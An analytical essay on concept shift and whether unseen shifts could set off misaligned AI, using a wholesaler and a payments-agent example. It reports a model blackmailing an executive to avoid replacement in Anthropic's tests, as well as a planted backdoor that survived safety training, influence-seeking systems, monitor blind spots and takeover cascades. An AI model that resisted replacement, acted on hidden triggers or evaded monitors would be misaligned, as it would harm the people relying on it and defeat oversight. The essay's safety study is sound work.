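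Tan and colleagues propose using past outcomes in place of present ones. A company that has checked for shifts many times with labelled data has records of which input changes accompanied a real shift, and it can use those records to interpret a new change without labels. Tan and colleagues report promising results in simulations. The approach assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful in a societal crisis.

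### Consequences that come back as inputs

A system that never receives formal outcomes may still receive evidence of their consequences, such as customer complaints, bounced payments, or repeat orders for goods that never came. Once this evidence reaches the system or its monitor, the concept shift has changed the inputs. The surge of sepsis alerts was a similarly visible change for the nurses at Michigan.

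Some consequences arrive early. The wholesaler's eight-week wait assumes that buyers still pay for what they ordered before the crisis. But buyers whose accounts are frozen can't pay those invoices either, and about 1,000 of them fall due every week. If 14% of these older invoices also went unpaid from the first day, the wholesaler could detect the crisis within hours by sorting its results by due date instead of order date:

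| Results the wholesaler uses | Time to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 | Loss on new orders by then |
|---|---|---|
| Older invoices, if buyers stop paying those too | Under four hours | About $800 |
| A random 5% of new orders on one-week terms | 2.5 weeks | About $27,500 |
| New orders on eight-week terms | Just over eight weeks | About $89,000 |

The older invoices help only if the crisis affects buyers' ability to pay. They would not help if it changed who was ordering or why, for instance if failing firms began stocking up on goods they did not expect to pay for. The American mortgage market had this problem when lenders stopped interviewing applicants. Only new loans became riskier, so the good record of older loans was falsely reassuring.

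Consequences can also be too rare for a monitor to detect the change quickly. The manufacturer makes ten early payments a week, and the first missing delivery comes to light after about four weeks. One payment in ten now buys nothing, so each payment with a known result provides about 0.21 nats of evidence. The manufacturer needs about 33 known results, which takes more than three further weeks. By then it has made about 73 early payments and lost about seven.

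The input monitor would also miss the change. If one message in 100 is normally a complaint about a late delivery, a missing delivery each week might raise that to two. The population stability index (PSI) would be 0.007, too small to trigger an alert, although a person who read the complaints might work out the cause immediately.

Fast monitoring doesn't help if a single decision does most of the damage. A manufacturer that prepaid for a year's supply in the first week of a crisis would learn of its mistake only when the deliveries stopped. The consequences may also fall on someone who has no contact with the system's operator, or who complains to another department.

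A good response to an alarm can cut off the evidence a monitor needs. If the wholesaler stops shipping large orders on credit, it no longer learns whether buyers would have paid for them, so it can't tell from its records when the banks have reopened. It could continue to ship ten large orders a week, chosen at random, at an expected cost of $750 a week while the crisis lasts. Once the unpaid rate fell back from 30% to 10%, it would need about 60 results to be confident of the recovery, which would take six weeks of shipments plus the eight-week payment terms.

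## Whether an unseen shift could set off misaligned behaviour

The wholesaler's system has the aim its owner intended, profitable sales, but it loses money in a crisis because it lacks a fact about its buyers. AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned systems, which try to do something other than what their operators want. A society might rely on many such systems for years without much going wrong, until a shock brought out their faults all at once. Whether that could happen while the systems' inputs looked normal depends on how the shock would change their behaviour.

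### A shock and a cascade

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a much-discussed version of this worry. It starts with proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, as reported crime is for actual crime. Because machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, Christiano expects it to pursue such proxies with growing power until they no longer track the goals. An automated police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them.

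Training might also produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well because performing well helps it gain influence, so its scores would not distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. It would stay useful for as long as that helped it gain influence. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce these systems, but finds it "very plausible" that it would by default.

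In Christiano's scenario, the danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. Influence-seeking systems would then stop behaving as intended because they could now gain more from the aftermath than from continued cooperation. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. A few automated systems go wrong and enlarge the disturbance, frightened people make it worse, and more systems "move further from their training distribution" and fail in turn.

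*What failure looks like* therefore relies on two mechanisms, and a monitor would be more likely to detect one than the other. A system that leaves its training distribution usually receives unfamiliar inputs, which an input-based detector is designed to flag. A change in incentives doesn't have to make the inputs look unfamiliar, but it can affect only a system that has some way of learning about it. The post doesn't discuss pure concept shift.

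### The system that carries on

If a crisis doesn't change the inputs, a fixed system acts as it would have in an ordinary week, for the same reason that input-based detectors can't register the change. A pure concept shift therefore can't set off new behaviour in any fixed system, whether its goals are good or bad, but it can make the old behaviour harmful. This argument isn't in Christiano's post, but it follows from the definition of pure concept shift, provided that the system doesn't learn from outcomes and that its memory counts as an input.

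Suppose the manufacturer's accounts agent learned in training to settle every payment request within a day, as a proxy for keeping suppliers reliable. Each early payment earns $200 in goodwill after interest but puts $10,000 at risk. In ordinary times the manufacturer gets nothing for one early payment in 200, which costs an average of $50 per request and leaves a gain of $150. In the crisis it gets nothing for one in ten, which costs an average of $1,000 and leaves a loss of $800. With ten requests a week, a weekly gain of $1,500 becomes a weekly loss of $8,000. The agent's score stays perfect throughout because it still settles every request within a day.

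Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which a proxy can fail. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the variety closest to a crisis, which they call a change in regime, the goal G relates to the proxy M differently on either side of a boundary a:

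G = M + x when M ≤ a

G = M + y when M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the measured speed no longer has its usual relation to the damage. In their account, pressure to raise M pushes the system over the boundary. A crisis could instead change the relation between x and y from outside while M stayed the same. They don't discuss that case, so applying their formula to it is an inference.

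*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that some failures occur when a system optimizes so hard that it leaves the typical range of actions. Keeping an agent close to what it has always done can therefore help prevent them. It doesn't protect against a pure concept shift, because the wrong action can be a typical one, such as paying a familiar supplier a familiar amount.

A proxy can also fail because it and the goal share a hidden cause. Suppose suppliers with spare cash both answer emails promptly and deliver reliably, so the agent treats promptness as a sign of reliability. If spare cash varies among suppliers as much as the random noise in each measure does, the correlation between promptness and reliability is 0.5. An emergency loan scheme that brought every supplier to the same level of cash would cut the correlation to zero. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, it would also narrow the spread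 of promptness among suppliers, here by about 29%. A monitor could detect this by tracking the spread, but not by tracking only the average.

The harm can continue after somebody has noticed it. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems. They may have no comparably efficient alternative, and a large enough population of AI systems could stop them. Only the first reason applies to a system that simply keeps working as it did before. A manufacturer that had let its accounts staff go might have nobody left who could judge which suppliers were sound.

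### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In an early demonstration from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a simple video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. The coin always lay at the far end of the level, so the training did not distinguish getting the coin from getting to the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

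Moving the coin was a covariate shift. The coin appeared on screen in places it had never been during training, and touching it would have earned the same reward as before. A monitor that compared the new screens with the old ones could have found the difference. In a pure concept shift, the screens would have looked the same while the reward moved somewhere the screen did not show. An agent that had learned to get the coin would then have failed, as would one that had learned to run to the end.

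The same reasoning applies to three imaginary agents that might handle the manufacturer's payments:

| What the agent aims at | Ordinary week | Crisis, same emails | Crisis, plus a report that the supplier's bank has frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer getting its goods | Pays | Pays | Holds the payment |
| Settling requests within a day | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Gaining influence | Pays | Pays | Depends on what it could gain |

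All three agents would behave the same way in the ordinary week and in the crisis with the same emails, and they would lose the manufacturer the same amount of money. A bad goal therefore adds no harm while the shift is unseen. It starts to matter when the agent receives something that would make an agent with the right goal change course.

This suggests a test that doesn't require a real crisis. The manufacturer could tell the agent that a supplier's bank has closed and see whether it still pays. A failure would be ambiguous, though, because the agent might have the right goal but disbelieve the report, as some models did with genuine news. The researchers would need to ask it what it believed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, however, that distribution shifts and systems that deceive their trainers could make misaligned goals hard to deal with during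 training.

### The system that recognises the crisis

A fixed system that acts differently in a crisis must have received different inputs, so a monitor could in principle detect the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fixed system's actions in two periods can never exceed the divergence between its inputs. Suppose an agent holds 1% of early payments in ordinary weeks and half of them in the crisis. Its actions have then diverged by 1.61 nats per request, so its inputs must have diverged by at least that much. A monitor that only counted held payments would have 1,000-to-1 evidence of a change after about five requests.

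Counting works only for behaviour that repeats. An agent that waited for the right moment to empty an account would need to do it only once. Catching it beforehand would require finding the cue in its inputs, but the monitor may not measure that cue. For example, a monitor that compares senders, amounts and types of request would detect nothing unusual in an ordinary invoice with an extra sentence about a bank closure, but the agent could read that sentence and act on it.

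Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite work in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model, so that it behaved badly if and only if its prompt contained a small, specific trigger. Three standard safety training methods, including training on human feedback, could not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the result doesn't show that models pick up such triggers unaided.

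A model's belief that a situation is real may also affect whether it misbehaves. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, a model that ran a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Every run was a simulation, so the model had not detected anything real. The result suggests that its behaviour varied with its belief, although something else in its reasoning might have influenced both.

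The wholesaler and the manufacturer could remedy missing context by supplying it, for instance by giving the agent the news. Neither Christiano nor Dung and Mai discuss the risk of doing this with a misaligned agent. The report that lets an aligned agent hold a payment could also let an influence-seeking agent recognize its opportunity. The manufacturer could avoid some of this risk by keeping the news from the agent and using a simple rule to block early payments to customers of any bank on the regulator's list of failures. The agent would then learn only that some payments had not gone through.

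### Why many systems could fail together

No single safety technique is fully reliable, so developers often stack several and hope that one will work when another fails, a strategy known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai use a calculation to show how much this strategy depends on the techniques failing independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated. A single technique that failed one time in 100 would be safer than the ten perfectly correlated ones.

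Dung and Mai then asked which of seven general conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three of the techniques fit easily into today's training methods: training on human ratings, training on another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The second and third have the same six weaknesses, and training on human ratings has five of those six. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system learns to behave well on its training cases but generalizes from them in a dangerous way. The exception is a proposal to build systems that explain and answer questions but do not act.

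They suggest combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity. Their table shows only one clear weakness that the two techniques share, dangerous generalization. A crisis seems most likely to expose this weakness, because a model that generalizes dangerously behaves differently outside its training cases.

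These judgements are based on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception is a weakness of iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The analysis also leaves out techniques for learning under distribution shift, which might help most in a crisis.

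Dung and Mai are concerned with several protections failing in one system. Similar arithmetic applies to the further possibility that one condition could make many separate systems fail. If 1,000 manufacturers each had an agent that made ten early payments a week, the earlier failure rates would mean that about 4.9% of the firms lost at least one payment in an ordinary week and about 65% did in a crisis week. If one week in 100 were a crisis, a firm would lose a payment in about 5.5% of weeks on average. Someone who knew only that average and assumed that the firms were independent would expect about 55 firms to lose a payment in a typical week, and more than 80 almost never. In the crisis week, about 650 would.

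Buying agents from different makers would not prevent this, because any agent that receives only the email lacks the same fact about the supplier's bank, however its maker trained it. Using different makers might help more against agents that recognise the crisis and misbehave, because those agents might respond to different cues and pursue different goals.

The failures could then spread. If each firm that fails brings down r others on average, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in all, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, the cascade continues until no firms are left to fail. Agents that keep paying failing suppliers in advance would raise r, since each payment makes the buyer more likely to fail if the supplier does.

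The spread would also change the inputs as payments bounced and complaints arrived, so the later stages would resemble the part of Christiano's scenario in which systems leave their training distribution. An unseen shift could start such a cascade, but the cascade itself probably couldn't stay unseen for long. The hidden stage would matter most where the first losses take weeks to appear, as they do for the manufacturer.

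Somebody would still have to notice the signs, as the nurses at Michigan noticed the surge of sepsis alerts. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects that a world with many AI systems could become hard for humans to understand, partly because the systems would think quickly and know their domains better than any person. People in such a world might not notice a similar surge, or might not know what it meant.

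### Doubts about the scenario

In a reply under the 2019 post, Christiano wrote that his median outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was not presenting the cascade as the most likely future. Other commenters doubted that failure, if it came, would look like the cascade.

Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which society might not recover from but which is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to influence than working within existing rules, especially if the systems expected people to take their influence back. He also pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders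 seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries.

A shock could make coordination easier. If many influence-seeking systems each expected the others to act when a war began, the war would serve as a signal and they would not need to exchange messages. A hidden change in the meaning of ordinary emails couldn't serve as a signal, because none of the systems would know it had happened. Coordinating this way therefore requires a public event that all the systems can recognise. People would know about the event too, though not necessarily what the systems were about to do.

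Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make these problems worse, since human organizations already chase easily measured targets and seek influence, and societies usually limit the harm. Christiano answered that machine learning is especially good at trying many things and repeating what works, which favours goals that are easy to measure, though he agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI. The history of default models in the American mortgage market partly supports Baumann, because lenders and investors relied on an outdated proxy for years without any misaligned AI. It gives less support to his claim that societies usually limit the harm.

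Jan Kulveit gave a more technical reason for hope. Influence-seeking might take more computation than simply doing the task, in which case training that penalizes wasted computation would tend to suppress it. He was unsure whether this would hold for much more capable systems. It also would not help with a system that merely carries on as before, since that takes no extra computation.

Ngo later returned to the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario because he found it too vague. It was unclear to him what the automated systems would be doing as they failed, and what would separate a shock that society could recover from and one that it could not. The first point is fairly clear for the early part of a crisis with normal-looking inputs, when the systems would be doing what they did the week before. The second is harder to settle. A manufacturer can stop further losses by switching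 off its payments agent once it discovers the failure. Ngo asked whether a failure would be irrecoverable only if AI systems controlled militaries or basic infrastructure, and the argument about unseen shifts does not answer that.
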